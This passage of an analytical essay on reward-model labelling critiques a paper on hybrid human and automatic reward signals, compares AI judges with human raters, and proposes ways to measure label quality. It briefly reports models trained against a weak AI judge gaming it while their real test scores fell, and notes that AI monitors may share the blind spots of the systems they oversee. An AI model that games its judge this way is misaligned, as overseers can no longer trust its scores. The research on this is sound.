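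| Reward model | Human labels only | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.399 | 0.458 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.441 | 0.465 |

Every result is worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. Limited information can bring accuracy down to 0.5, but accuracy well below that means the scores contain information that is inversely related to the correct answers. Reversing BERT-tiny's predictions, for example, would make them right 60% of the time. A mistake in the data or code could produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't discuss the problem. TinyLlama's score is also a doubtful example of independent evidence, because the model learned from human writing and the probability of an answer doesn't show whether it is true or helpful.

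When Rodriguez Dominguez reversed 40% of the training labels at random, BERT-tiny's accuracy on human labels fell only from 0.399 to 0.389. The model probably learned very little from the training labels, since reversing so many of them hardly mattered. He, however, presents the hybrid's steadier results as robustness to noise.

He also varied the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 16,000. Over that range, accuracy with human labels alone rose from 0.373 to 0.437 for BERT-tiny, from 0.355 to 0.441 for DistilRoBERTa and from 0.349 to 0.457 for RoBERTa-base, with no sign that it had reached a limit. Human labels alone gave higher accuracy than the hybrid in 4 of the 12 comparisons, although he claims that the hybrid matched or exceeded them at every size.

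In an artificial task with a known reward, the hybrid's scores were much closer to the true reward than the human-only scores were. But accuracy was close to chance both with no weight on the human signal (0.510) and with all the weight on it (0.493).

The clearest improvement came on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the added signal was 1 if a solution's answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. Accuracy was 0.696 with the human score alone, 0.983 when the added signal had equal weight, and 1.000 when it had three-quarters of the weight or more. The answer key alone can rank these pairs perfectly, so the experiment only shows how much weight it must have to override the human score.

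On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the added signal recorded whether a program was correct. That signal alone was right every time, but the hybrid scored 0.481, the same as the human score alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to the way he put the two scores on a common scale, which he says removed the difference between correct and incorrect programs. Ordinary scaling would keep that difference. If half the programs in a batch are correct, it turns the ones into +1 and the zeros into −1.

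He may instead have scaled each pair separately. Both signals would then give +1 to one program and −1 to the other, so with equal weights they would cancel whenever they disagreed. If the code counted these ties as errors, the hybrid would get exactly the human-only score.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues provides better evidence for outside checks. Training on true correctness made a model more accurate and its wrong answers less misleading. But this experiment also used a perfect check, and real checks cover only part of what people want. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still not do what the user asked.

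### AI judges and written principles

An AI model that labels answers has no direct access to what a particular person wants. Its verdicts depend on its training, its prompt and any labels it has been given. By the data processing inequality, its verdicts can't contain more information about that person's intent than those sources contain together.

An AI judge can still make much better use of a small amount of information. Suppose a hospital writes the rule "never suggest a dose without asking the patient's weight", which picks out one of 1024 equally likely policies. The rule conveys 10 bits about the hospital's intent. Conveying as much with labels that are right 70% of the time would take about 84 labels, even with ideal questions. A judge can then apply the rule to a million pairs of answers. Its labels still carry at most 10 bits about which policy the hospital chose, but they show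 how the rule applies in a million cases.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, an AI judge compares answers using a short list of written principles, and its verdicts replace human labels about harm. The principles leave much to interpretation. When the judge is instructed to prefer the less harmful answer, what it treats as harm depends partly on what other people wrote in its training data.

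Where right answers exist, AI judges are often more accurate than ordinary raters:

| Task | Individual raters | Majority of raters | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts, Jain and colleagues | 75.1% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| All eight datasets, Xu and colleagues | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| Long passages (QuALITY) | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Spotting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |

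The last two rows are datasets from the study by Xu and colleagues. Both studies recruited their raters online, so experts might have done better. The AI models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better too.

These comparisons measure knowledge of facts, not of what a person wants. When judging preferences, AI judges can share a bias, such as the tendency, described earlier, to favor the second answer. Xu and colleagues warn that an AI judge may also share the blind spots of the system it monitors.

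Training can exploit an AI judge's weaknesses too. When Oh and colleagues trained models against a weak judge, some beat their starting versions in more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their average score on standard tests fell by over 10 points.

### Measuring the labels

To tell whether any of these methods helps, designers should record how long each label takes, how often raters make the same choice when shown an item again, and how accurate they are on items with known answers.

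Raters in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues judged about 25 sentences an hour. If true and false sentences were equally common and raters judged both equally well, an accuracy of 75.1% would give 0.19 bits per rating, or 4.8 bits an hour. A slower procedure with 85% accuracy would give 0.39 bits per rating, so it would supply more information per hour as long as each rating took less than about twice as long.

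To measure consistency, designers can show raters some pairs again after a few days, with the answers in the opposite order. Pairs in which the correct answer is known can expose consistent mistakes. For example, they can reveal that a rater always prefers the longer answer, if the longer answer is wrong in some of the pairs.

Test items with known answers have to be numerous and varied. With 300 items, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 5 points, but with ten examples of a particular mistake, the margin is 27 points. If raters have AI help, designers should record the raters' accuracy separately for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong, and measure it again as the raters gain experience.

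Matters of taste have no answer key, but an experiment's designers can make a partial one. They can ask raters to describe what they want before showing them any answers, then include pairs in which one answer plainly goes against that description. A rater who picks that answer has either made a mistake or changed their mind, and the designers can ask which.
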